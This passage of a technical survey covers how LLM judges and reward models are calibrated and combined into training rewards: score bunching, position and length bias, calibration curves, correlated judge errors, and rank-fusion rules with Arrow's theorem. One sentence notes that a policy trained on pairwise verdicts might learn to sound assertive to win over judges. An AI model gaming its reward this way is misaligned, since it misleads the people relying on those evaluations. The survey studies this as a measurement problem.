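A judge's average score can also be nearly right while its scores are bunched too closely together. One GPT-OSS-120B judge averaged 0.12 points above the workers, but its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points higher because many of its scores fell near the threshold of 7. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a GPT-5 judge that could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. The top-scoring response tied with at least one other 99% of the time, so best-of-N selection was mostly a random choice among the tied responses.

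Bunching can erase differences that the judge would otherwise express. In the running example, the judge scored A, B, C and D at 6, 8, 7 and 5. Suppose a second judge agrees completely but uses only the upper half of the scale, so its scores would be 8, 9, 8.5 and 7.5. If the second judge must use whole numbers and rounds up, A and D both get 8, and B and C both get 9.

The choice of scale matters too. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best score range varied with the judge and the dataset. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen 2.5 model graded students' short answers to science questions. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two possible labels to 57% with five. Some drop is expected because guessing works less often with five labels, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

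Deng and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each answer to see whether its consistency indicated accuracy. When they kept only the answers on which all ten runs agreed, accuracy was 81.1% with two labels and 64.1% with five. With a looser requirement that kept nearly all the answers, it was 77.4% and 59.3%. Requiring full agreement therefore raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, and more than a third of the unanimous judgments with five labels were still wrong.

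### Right order, wrong scale

Lyu and Thompson illustrate the difference between order and scale with a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 puts them in the same order but accepts none, while the worker accepts three. Adding 4 to each of the judge's scores would make them match the worker's.

A judge that rates the same summaries 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 has the same average and spread as the worker and accepts three summaries. But it ranks them backwards, and no adjustment that preserves order can fix that.

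Real judges usually have some of both problems. To measure order, Lyu and Thompson took pairs of responses that workers had rated differently and scored a judge 1 for the right order, 0 for the wrong one and 0.5 for a tie. The median configuration averaged 0.631, and the best that covered nearly the whole test set reached 0.658. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies, trained on other workers' ratings, reached 0.643. The judges' scores contained some information about the order, but not much more than word frequencies do. Part of the disagreement between judges and workers may come from the workers, because only one worker rated each response.

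Choosing a judge by its ranking accuracy can mean choosing one with worse scores. Lyu and Thompson changed the prompt of one fine-tuned judge so that it saw examples and scored several responses together. The judge then ranked responses more accurately, but its average scores for tasks and occupations agreed less with the workers' averages.

If every judge scores every response to a prompt, a judge's leniency adds the same constant to each response's score and doesn't change how the responses compare. But leniency matters when a score must pass a threshold, when training compares responses to different prompts, or when different judges score different responses. Differences in how widely judges spread their scores matter whenever developers add the scores together, as with any rewards on different scales.

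### Stated scores, expected scores and pairwise choices

Developers can get more information from a judge without changing its scale. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token. If a judge assigns probability $q(v)$ to the score $v$, its expected score is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_v v\,q(v).$$

Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% probability of scoring 7 and 40% of scoring 8, and another a 90% probability of scoring 7 and 10% of scoring 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.9. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that using the expected score worked better than using the most likely one, whether the judge rated responses singly, in pairs or in lists. The expected score usually did better in JudgeMoE's tests too. Asking the judge to reason first often reduced accuracy,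 because it concentrated the probability on a single score.

For a yes-or-no question, the corresponding number is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled verdict as a one-bit version of this number that discards most of the ranking information and creates many ties. Some developers can't compute these numbers, because some commercial services hide token probabilities or return them for only the 20 most likely tokens. An expected score also treats all steps on the scale as equal in size, which the judge's wording does not guarantee.

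Asking a judge to choose between two responses avoids the need for a scale. In the GPT-5 study, the judge compared 7,000 pairs of responses and could answer A, B or "tie". In 3,662 of these pairs, its separate scores had tied although the reference ratings favoured one response. The direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of those pairs and was 78.5% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the judge could detect differences that its scores did not show.

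However, a judge asked to choose will often name a winner even when it has little reason to. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on pairs of responses whose scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Both judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, and on many questions where the scores were nearly equal, the winner changed between runs.

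Pairwise judges can also be easier to mislead. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added distracting features, such as an assertive tone, to some responses. This reversed pairwise preferences far more often than it reversed the order of separately given scores. When the worse response was more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped substantially, especially if the two responses were close in quality. Separate scores remained reliable in these cases. A policy trained on pairwise verdicts might therefore learn to sound assertive.

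The order in which a judge sees the responses matters as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges all tended to favour the response shown as A, even though the prompt told them to avoid this. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, correct for it by asking about each pair in both orders. If $p_{ij}$ is the judge's probability of preferring $i$ when $i$ comes first, and $p_{ji}$ its probability of preferring $j$ when $j$ comes first, the corrected value is

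$$p'_{ij} = \tfrac12\big(p_{ij} + 1 - p_{ji}\big).$$

If a judge prefers $i$ with 70% probability in one order and $j$ with 60% probability in the other, its corrected probability of preferring $i$ is 55%, which is close to a tie.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether to keep these probabilities or only the winners. They used eight small open models as judges to compare summaries of news articles, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's comparisons. For six of the eight judges, using only the winners gave an overall ranking closer to human ratings. When they combined all eight judges, using the probabilities gave the closer ranking. They suggest that a single judge's probabilities are often inconsistent with each other, and that some of these errors average out across judges.

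### Fitting judge scores to human ratings

To calibrate a judge, developers have people rate a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. They then fit a curve that converts judge scores to human ratings and apply it to new responses. With an offset $a_k$ and a slope $b_k$ for judge $k$, the curve is a straight line:

$$\hat{h} = a_k + b_k\, j_k,$$

where $j_k$ is the judge's score and $\hat{h}$ the predicted human rating. The offset corrects leniency, and the slope corrects spread. If developers fit the line by least squares, the slope is

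$$b_k = \rho_k\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_k$ are their standard deviations. If both have the same spread and their correlation is 0.25, a gap of 4 points from the judge becomes a predicted gap of 1 point. Unreliable judges therefore lose influence when developers add the calibrated scores. Converting each judge's scores to z-scores would give them all the same spread, however unreliable they were.

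Offsets take the fewest labels to estimate. If the difference between a judge's score and a human rating typically varies by 2 points, 100 labels are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 points, and 400 labels to within about 0.2. These figures assume the labelled responses are a random sample of those the judge will score later.

When the human label is a yes or no, such as whether a response is acceptable, a logistic curve is more suitable:

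$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \sigma(a_k + b_k\, j_k).$$

With $a_k = -12$ and $b_k = 2$, a score of 6 means a 50% chance and a score of 7 means 88%. For a more lenient judge with the same slope but an offset of $-16$, a score of 8 means a 50% chance. The converted values then mean the same thing for both judges. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that, on every dataset tested, related methods fitted to a small number of human labels predicted human ratings more accurately than the judges' raw answers did.

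Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the curve's shape except that it never falls. It works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled responses by the judge's score and average the human ratings at each score.
2. Wherever a higher judge score has a lower human average, merge the two groups and use their joint average.
3. Repeat until the averages no longer fall.

Suppose the judge gave equal numbers of responses a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and people rated those groups 3.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.6 on average. People rated the 6s higher than the 7s, so calibration gives both groups their mean, 4.0. In the running example, B would get 4.6 and D would get 3.0. A and C would tie at 4.0, because the human ratings do not support the judge's preference between them.

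*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used this method on three judges that scored medical diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. It fitted a separate curve for each judge on each of four measures, using about 330 panel evaluations. The curves removed the average difference between the judges' scores and the panel's, and brought the judges' scores much closer to each other. They also compressed the scores toward the top of the scale, because every score rose but none could exceed 5.

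A flexible calibration curve can overfit a small sample. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfit when the combined judge scores took only a few different values. It recommends a smoother curve with a penalty on complexity when at least 30% of the data is available for calibration, and the two-parameter logistic curve otherwise. Adding judges also increases the number of labels needed. According to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), simple ways of combining judges often captured most of the useful information on current benchmarks, because complex ones need more labels to estimate how the judges interact.

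### What calibration cannot fix

The largest comparison of these methods, *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), shows that they change the scale of the scores but not their order. It tested 17 methods with four judges on five datasets. Fourteen methods gave a statistically significant improvement over the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. This is unsurprising for calibration curves that never fall, because they cannot reverse the order of two scores.

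The best method overall was quantile matching, which converts each score to the human rating at the same percentile:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big),$$

where $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's scores at or below $j$, and $F_H$ is the same function for human ratings. If 30% of the judge's scores are 6 or lower and 30% of human ratings are 3 or lower, a 6 becomes a 3.

Quantile matching can reproduce the distribution of human ratings even when a judge is inaccurate, because it ignores which human rating belongs to which response. A judge that scored at random could match the distribution perfectly, and the backwards judge would keep its scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Least squares, by contrast, would give the random judge a slope near zero. Quantile matching therefore suits developers who want to estimate what share of responses people would accept, but it is riskier for deciding how much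 to trust a judge.

Lyu and Thompson's results show the same limit. Calibration curves fitted on some tasks removed most of the average bias on other tasks from the same survey, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings.

Information beyond the judge's score can correct the judge's ranking of responses. The method in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) predicts the human rating from the judge's score and the response's length, then applies isotonic regression to the prediction. If the judge favours long answers, a short answer can move ahead of a longer one with a slightly higher raw score. Including length improved ranking accuracy in the paper's experiments.

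Calibration also assumes that a judge's score keeps matching the same human rating. If an 8 goes with an average rating of 4.6 on summaries but 3.6 on code, a curve fitted to summaries would overrate code that scores 8 by one point. Subasic and colleagues fitted separate curves for each dataset and quality, and found that the dataset affected success more than any other factor. Developers who change the task, the prompt or the judge therefore need at least a small set of new labels to check the old curve.

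Human raters also differ in how they use a rating scale, so *LLM-Rubric* (2025) calibrates a judge separately to each rater. A curve fitted to everyone's ratings together reproduces a mixture of their ways of using the scale.

### A jury with a reliability scale for each judge

Qian and colleagues propose a way to rescale judges without human labels. Their model, BT-σ, gives each response $i$ a score $s_i$ and each judge $k$ a scale $\sigma_k$. It assumes that judge $k$ prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

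$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma_k}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ without a subscript is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate unit for each judge. Suppose one judge prefers a response with 88% probability and another with 73%, which correspond to log-odds of 2 and 1. If their scales are 0.5 and 1, both judges are reporting the same gap of 1 point.

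The model first corrects each probability for the order in which the judge saw the responses. It then finds the scores and scales that together best fit all the probabilities. A judge whose comparisons fit no single ranking gets a large $\sigma_k$, so its preferences have little effect on the final scores.

Qian and colleagues tested the model on news summaries (SummEval) and replies in conversations (Topical-Chat). The following figures are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four qualities such as coherence:

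| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, winners only | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, probabilities | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| The same, with each judge first calibrated to human labels | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-σ, probabilities | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| BT-σ, winners only | 48.3 | 60.2 |

BT-σ did slightly better than calibration with human labels, even though Qian and colleagues fitted that calibration on the test data. Using only the winners did better on Topical-Chat, where the judges were less consistent. BT-σ's advantage over an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit was small on both datasets. On SummEval, the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored 50.4, almost the same as all eight together. But a developer would need human labels to identify Gemma as the best judge, and BT-σ doesn't need any.

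BT-σ needs no labels, so developers can refit it whenever the task changes, but it needs many comparisons. Qian and colleagues had every judge compare every pair in both orders, which takes 240 comparisons per judge for the 16 summaries of one article. They also needed the judges' token probabilities, which limited them to open models.

The scale $\sigma_k$ measures how sharp and consistent a judge's preferences are, which is only indirectly related to accuracy. Across the eight judges on SummEval, $1/\sigma_k$ correlated at 0.90 with consistency and 0.72 with agreement with human ratings. A judge that doubled the log-odds of all its preferences would get a scale about half as large, and so more influence, without any new information about the responses. If most judges consistently prefer longer answers, BT-σ treats them as reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method without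 outside labels can tell such a majority from a correct one.

### Tests of averaging scores

Many developers skip calibration and simply average the judges' scores. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, tested this in a method that trains a Qwen3-8B model to write rubrics as well as responses. A rubric earns a reward when a small judge using it gives the preferred response a higher score than the other one. Li and colleagues compared several ways of combining five such judges. They measured how well the resulting rubrics identified good responses on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and how well the trained policy did on twelve other benchmarks:

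| Training reward | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, with a format reward | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| Average score | 37.9% | 67.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 66.2% |
| Share of votes, minus a penalty for disagreement | 45.7% | 67.7% |
| Average margin, with a format reward | 46.2% | 66.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that averaging scores from differently calibrated judges destroys the ordering. But the margin rule averages scores too, because for $J$ judges with scores $s_j^+$ and $s_j^-$ for the two responses,

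$$\frac1J\sum_{j}\big(s_j^+ - s_j^-\big) = \bar{s}^{+} - \bar{s}^{-}.$$

The average margin is positive exactly when the preferred response has the higher average score. The difference between averaging and the margin rule is therefore more likely to come from the format reward, which encouraged rubrics that the judges could read. With a single judge, adding that reward to the margin raised the RewardBench 2 result from 37.2% to 46.0%, a gain about as large as the difference between the two rules. Averaging also produced a slightly better policy than the margin rule.

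Combining five judges did not clearly improve on using one. The margin rule led by only 0.2 points on RewardBench 2, and every combination produced a worse policy than the single judge. The benchmark test somewhat favoured the single-judge rubrics, because it used the same judge that had trained them. With an OLMo judge not used in training, rubrics from the vote-and-penalty rule scored 45.1%, compared with 43.9% for the single-judge rubrics.

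In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop when they averaged reward models. They used 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones. Averaging the raw scores of the best 2, 10 and 50 models from the benchmark's leaderboard gave success rates of 87.4%, 77.9% and 51.5%, compared with 87.2% for the best single model.

The added models ranked lower on the leaderboard, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Picking one model at random for each prompt succeeded 78.4% of the time, far more often than averaging all 50. Differences in the models' units probably contributed.

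The test's definition of success also depended on the scores' units. Feng and colleagues converted the four scores to shares by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and required the good response to have a share above 0.5. If the other three responses have equal scores, the good one needs a lead of more than $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points. Suppose one model puts it ahead by 1.5 points and another by 0.3. Both models rank it first, but the average lead of 0.9 counts as a failure. Some of the reported failures may therefore be correct rankings with small gaps.

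Choosing a suitable reward model for each prompt worked better than averaging. When GPT-5.1 chose based on descriptions of the models, the success rate was 90.4%.

### Errors that judges share

Combining judges adds little if they make the same mistakes, even if each judge is perfectly calibrated. Kohli measured this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges classified 1,000 items from each of three datasets on relations between sentences (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI), and Kohli used the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer. A fourth test used 1,000 pairwise choices from RewardBench.

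The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8\times 0.391)$, or about 2.2 independent votes. The other tests gave between 2.0 and 2.5. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

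| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Unanimity was also weak evidence that the judges were right. When all nine agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but if their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more similar.

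Kohli tested votes, but the same formula applies to averaged scores. If each judge's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{v}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big) = \frac{v}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Averaging the scores of nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 reduces the typical error to 68% of a single judge's. If the errors were independent, it would fall to 33%. Calibration can remove each judge's constant leniency, but neither calibration nor converting the scores to ranks would remove a tendency shared by all the judges to overrate the same response.

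Weighting judges' votes by their accuracy, or estimating the judges' error patterns from their agreement with each other, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A method that directly used the correlations between judges recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Weights that change from one response to the next may do better. JudgeMoE combines the judges' full score distributions and chooses the weights separately for each example. Across 16 combinations of dataset and quality, its rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.039 higher than the best single judge's, and it was higher in 12 of the 16. These weights can help when different judges are reliable on different examples, but they cannot correct a mistake that every judge makes.

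## How do rank-based rules combine several reward signals?

Rank fusion removes differences in units, but there are several rules for merging the signals' rankings, and they can give different results. The next table shows each response's rank on the three signals in the running example, where 1 is best, and its total under each of three merging rules.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Judge | Borda points | Majority wins | Reciprocal rank fusion |
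|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.04789 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.04865 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.04840 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.04712 |

All three rules give the order B, C, A, D. Adding the raw scores put A first.

### Four rules

The Borda count gives a response one point for every response it beats on each signal. B beats two others on helpfulness, two on safety and three according to the judge, for a total of 7. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves again, for human annotators, that a Bradley–Terry fit also orders responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. B fits this description because it comes first on only one signal but never falls below second. Critics usually object that the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people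 love and others dislike.

Pairwise majority compares two responses at a time, and the one that more signals prefer wins. B beats A and C by two signals to one, and D by three to none. The Copeland rule ranks responses by their number of majority wins. Majorities can form a cycle even when every signal is consistent. If one signal ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

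As in RRC, Kemeny's rule resolves such cycles by picking the order $\pi$ that contradicts the fewest pairwise verdicts:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_{k}\sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi \text{ and signal } k \text{ order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}\big].$$

In the running example, each of the three signals judges six pairs of responses, giving 18 verdicts. The order B, C, A, D contradicts four of them, and the order from the raw sum, A, B, C, D, contradicts six. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which uses the rule to rank models across several metrics, notes that the number of possible orders grows factorially. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and eight have 40,320. According to *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), the rule handles incomplete rankings well, which would help when a signal scores only some of the responses.

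Reciprocal rank fusion adds the reciprocals of the ranks after increasing each rank by a constant $c$, usually 60:

$$\text{RRF}(y) = \sum_k \frac{1}{c + \text{rank}_k(y)}.$$

With only four responses, this is almost the same as the Borda count, because moving from second to first adds only 7% more to a response's score than moving from fourth to third. A small constant $c$ gives first places more weight. Suppose one response ranks first on one signal and fourth on another, while a second response ranks second on both. The first response wins if $c$ is below 2 and loses if it is above 2.

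### What document search showed

Reciprocal rank fusion comes from document search, where different systems also score the same items in different units. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, devised it as a simple baseline for merging the systems' results. They wanted high ranks to matter most but low ranks to still count, and they added the constant to limit the influence of a single system that puts an odd document first. Moving from second to first raises a document's score about 80 times as much as moving from 501st to 500th.

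In a pilot test, Cormack and colleagues merged the rankings from 30 configurations of one search engine. The merged ranking had a mean average precision of 0.215, compared with 0.202 for the best single configuration. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. Any value of the method's constant from 20 to 100 gave nearly the same result. In seven further tests, the method beat Condorcet Fuse, a majority-based rule, every time, and beat CombMNZ, a rule based on the sum of the systems' scores, in six. On a larger dataset, CombMNZ was slightly ahead, at 0.611 to 0.605, but the difference could easily be chance. Cormack and colleagues suspect that majority voting does worse because many weak preferences can overrule a few much stronger ones.

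CombMNZ used the systems' scores without calibrating them, so these results mainly show that ranks can beat badly scaled scores. Better scaling changed the result in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022), which merged keyword search with search by meaning. A weighted sum of normalized scores did better than reciprocal rank fusion, both on the kind of data used for tuning and on other data. Reciprocal rank fusion was also sensitive to its constants, unlike in the earlier pilot.

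### Restoring some of the strength

If A's safety score falls from −1 to −10, none of the totals in the table change, because A already ranks last on safety. Ranks also inflate small differences. C's 0.2-point lead over B on safety counts as much as A's 5-point lead over B on helpfulness.

A veto is the simplest remedy. A developer could reject every response with a safety score below −0.5, which would rule out A, and rank the rest. But a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so the limit needs an outside standard, such as the score of a fixed reference response. The veto would also accept a response scoring −0.49 but reject one scoring −0.51, just as it would reject one scoring −10. A veto based on ranks, which rejects the response ranked last on safety, needs no outside standard, but it would remove one response even if all four were safe and keep three even if all four were dangerous.

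Developers can also give a reliable check priority and use ranks only among responses with the same result. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tried this with software-engineering agents. A judge looked at all the attempts with the same test outcome and scored each from 1 to 5, and the score became a bonus of limited size. This variant produced no clear improvement in preliminary experiments, and the researchers did not tune it further. The paper also notes that such rankings lack an absolute quality scale that holds across tasks.

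A rule can also give some signals more weight than others. *ViLLA-MMBench* (2025), which merges movie recommendations, multiplies each system's Borda points by a weight. In the running example, C overtakes B if safety has more than twice the weight of each other signal, and A overtakes B if helpfulness has more than four times the weight of each other signal. Weights express how much each signal matters, but they can't make a safety score of −10 count against A more than a score of −1 if A ranks last either way.

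A minimum margin treats small differences as ties. If a safety gap below 0.5 counts as a tie, with half a point for each response, B and C tie on safety and their Borda totals become 7.5 and 5.5. The developer has to choose the margin in the signal's own units, which requires some trust in the size of the gaps. Ties can also be inconsistent: with scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the middle response ties with both others, yet the third beats the first.

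The most direct remedy is to award the size of each win instead of one point. For a group of $G$ responses with mean score $\bar r$, this gives

$$\sum_{j}(r_i - r_j) = G\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

which is the raw score again, apart from a shift and a multiplier. Adding these totals across signals brings back the original problem with units. A compromise is to award $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, the chance of a win under the Bradley–Terry model. A's expected wins on safety are then 0.62 when it scores −1 and almost 0 when it scores −10. Severity now matters, but the drop can cost A at most 0.62 points, and the result again depends on the unit of the safety score.

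### Dependence on the other candidates

Most rank-based rules can reverse the order of two responses when a third one appears or disappears. Suppose five judges rank three new responses. Three judges rank them X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. The Borda totals are

$$X = 3\times 2 = 6, \qquad Y = 3\times 1 + 2\times 2 = 7, \qquad Z = 2\times 1 = 2,$$

so Y wins. If Z is absent, X beats Y by 3 to 2, although no judge has changed its opinion of either response. Reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60 reverses in the same way.

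One argument for letting Z affect the result is that two judges place X below Z as well as below Y, which may mean that they consider X much worse than Y. Rank differences would then roughly measure how strongly judges prefer one response to another. But they also depend on how many responses happen to fall in between. With four responses like Z in the group instead of one, Y beats X by 22 to 15.

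Majority voting and Kemeny's rule put X ahead of Y whether or not Z is present. But when majorities form a cycle, removing one option can also reverse the order Kemeny's rule gives to two others. In the earlier example of a judge voting eight times on each pair, the rule gave the order A, B, C, but without B, C would beat A by 5 to 3.

The policy that generates the candidates changes during training. Early on, it may produce many responses like Z, and the Borda count then ranks Y above X. Once such responses become rare, the Borda count ranks X above Y, and training begins to push the policy towards X instead. The ranking can also reverse between groups sampled at the same stage, because one group may include Z and the next may not. A weighted sum of raw scores avoids this problem because each total depends only on the response itself, but a sum of z-scores doesn't, because other responses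 affect the mean and standard deviation.

One version of RRC compares each response with fixed anchors, which also removes the dependence on the group. The result then depends on which anchors the developer chooses. Anchors that include many responses like Z would favour Y throughout training.

Evaluations that use Borda points have the same weakness. In *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, Theerthala (2025) had two judge models rank eight language models' financial advice on 504 questions, and averaged the Borda points over repeated rankings. Each model's average depends partly on which seven other models took part, so adding several similar models could change the order of the original eight.

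### Arrow's theorem and comparable scores

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some defect of this kind is unavoidable. His theorem, which he published in its first form in 1950, concerns rules that merge two or more rankings of at least three options into one ranking. In its standard modern form, it states that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking, possibly with ties, for every possible combination of input rankings.
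2. If every input ranks one option above another, the merged ranking does too.
3. The merged order of two options depends only on how the inputs order those two.
4. No single input is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the merged ranking always follows.

The Borda count, Kemeny's rule and reciprocal rank fusion all violate the third condition. Pairwise majority satisfies the third but violates the first, because it can produce cycles. With only two responses per prompt, the theorem does not apply, and majority voting meets all four conditions.

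Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when scores replace ranks, if each signal's scores have their own arbitrary unit and zero. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. For example, this can turn safety scores of −1 and 0.6 into −10 and 0.6. If the merged order of two responses may depend only on their own scores, and must not change when a signal's unit or zero changes, the rule can use only the order of those scores, so Arrow's theorem applies as it does to ranks.

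The impossibility disappears if scores are comparable across signals. Adding the scores meets all four conditions if the signals share a common unit. Ranking each response by its lowest score also meets them if score levels are comparable.

A developer who chooses weights for a sum decides how to convert the signals' scores to a common unit. The resulting rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions, but this does not imply that the weights are right or that the gaps between scores mean anything. Arrow's theorem establishes that every rank-based rule must violate at least one of the conditions for some combination of rankings. Such combinations may be rare or harmless in a particular pipeline, so the theorem does not imply that rank fusion works badly in practice.

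The ban on dictators also matters less for signals than for people. A developer may want correctness to always override style. A rule that compares responses on correctness and uses style only to break ties meets the first three conditions but makes correctness the dictator. The objection to such a rule is stronger when the signals represent different groups of users.

A rank-based rule can satisfy the conditions that Arrow's theorem allows and still produce an unfair outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences, making up 60% and 40% of the population. It compared a Bradley–Terry model with a rule based on Copeland scores, in an example designed to make the Bradley–Terry model contradict a unanimous preference. The Copeland-based rule contradicted neither unanimous preferences nor the majority ranking.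 But with enough comparisons, each method's top response gave the worse-off group a utility of −2.

### Tests of ranks against scores

Few experiments directly compare rank fusion with score fusion on the signals used to train language models. The clearest test comes from Fan and colleagues, who included an order-only method, RLVR², in their study of rubrics. For each criterion, RLVR² converts the judge's scores into wins, ties and losses between responses, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. It then averages the results over the criteria. The table shows how often each method put a whole group of responses in the correct order:

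| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | RLVR² | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 66.0% | 77.2% |
| Mistral 7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 13.8% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.1% |

Using only the order of the scores clearly hurt performance in the first setting and made little difference in the others. With the Qwen judge, RLVR² trailed raw scores by one group out of 417 on PointRubric and led by ten out of 565 on RubricHub-6. On a separate set of PointRubric prompts, it trailed by 5.2 percentage points with Mistral and 2.9 with Qwen. Clipping worked better than either alternative in all four settings.

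The test favours methods that keep the level of a score, because the correct order depends on how many criteria each response satisfies. A criterion that every response satisfies should not affect their order. Ranks can still separate the responses by small differences in the judge's confidence, and give those differences as much weight as a real failure on another criterion. Fan and colleagues trained policies on raw and clipped scores but not on RLVR², so the comparison covers only ranking accuracy.

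In a smaller test, described in *Inductive Bias Extraction and Matching for LLM Prompts*, Angel and Ferraro (2025) asked language models to choose the next step in a set of instructions from five candidates. The model rated each candidate from 1 to 10 on feasibility and on progress toward the goal. The researchers combined the two ratings in four ways: their sum, their product, the sum of their ranks and the product of their ranks. The product of ranks worked best, but they used 66 questions with no separate set for choosing the rule, so its advantage may not carry over to other questions.

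They numbered the ranks from 0 for the worst candidate upward, which makes the product act as a veto on last place. In the running example, the products are

$$A = 3\cdot 0\cdot 1 = 0, \quad B = 2\cdot 2\cdot 3 = 12, \quad C = 1\cdot 3\cdot 2 = 6, \quad D = 0\cdot 1\cdot 0 = 0.$$

B wins again, but A ties with D, although A beats D on two of the three signals. With more signals, every response might come last on one of them, making every product 0. The result also depends on where the numbering starts. Suppose two signals rank five responses, and one response is best on one signal and worst on the other, while another is second-worst on both. Their products are 0 and 1 if the ranks start from 0, but 5 and 4 if they start from 1, so the order of the two responses reverses. The product therefore relies on a meaningful zero, which ranks do not have.

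*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined forecasts by people and language models about new ventures, and found similar results with Borda counts, Copeland scores, summed wins and summed z-scores. The z-scores came from win counts in each evaluator's pairwise comparisons, so even this seemingly cardinal method used only ordinal judgments. The study therefore does not test whether using the sizes of scores helps.

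Rank fusion can also leave doubtful pairs undecided. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng et al., 2025) used this approach to build a benchmark for reward models that follow written principles. Four judge models scored and ranked responses from ten language models. An algorithm then searched each judge's ranking for the longest sequence of responses in which enough judges, such as three of the four, supported the order of every pair. The longest one found became the core of the consensus ranking.

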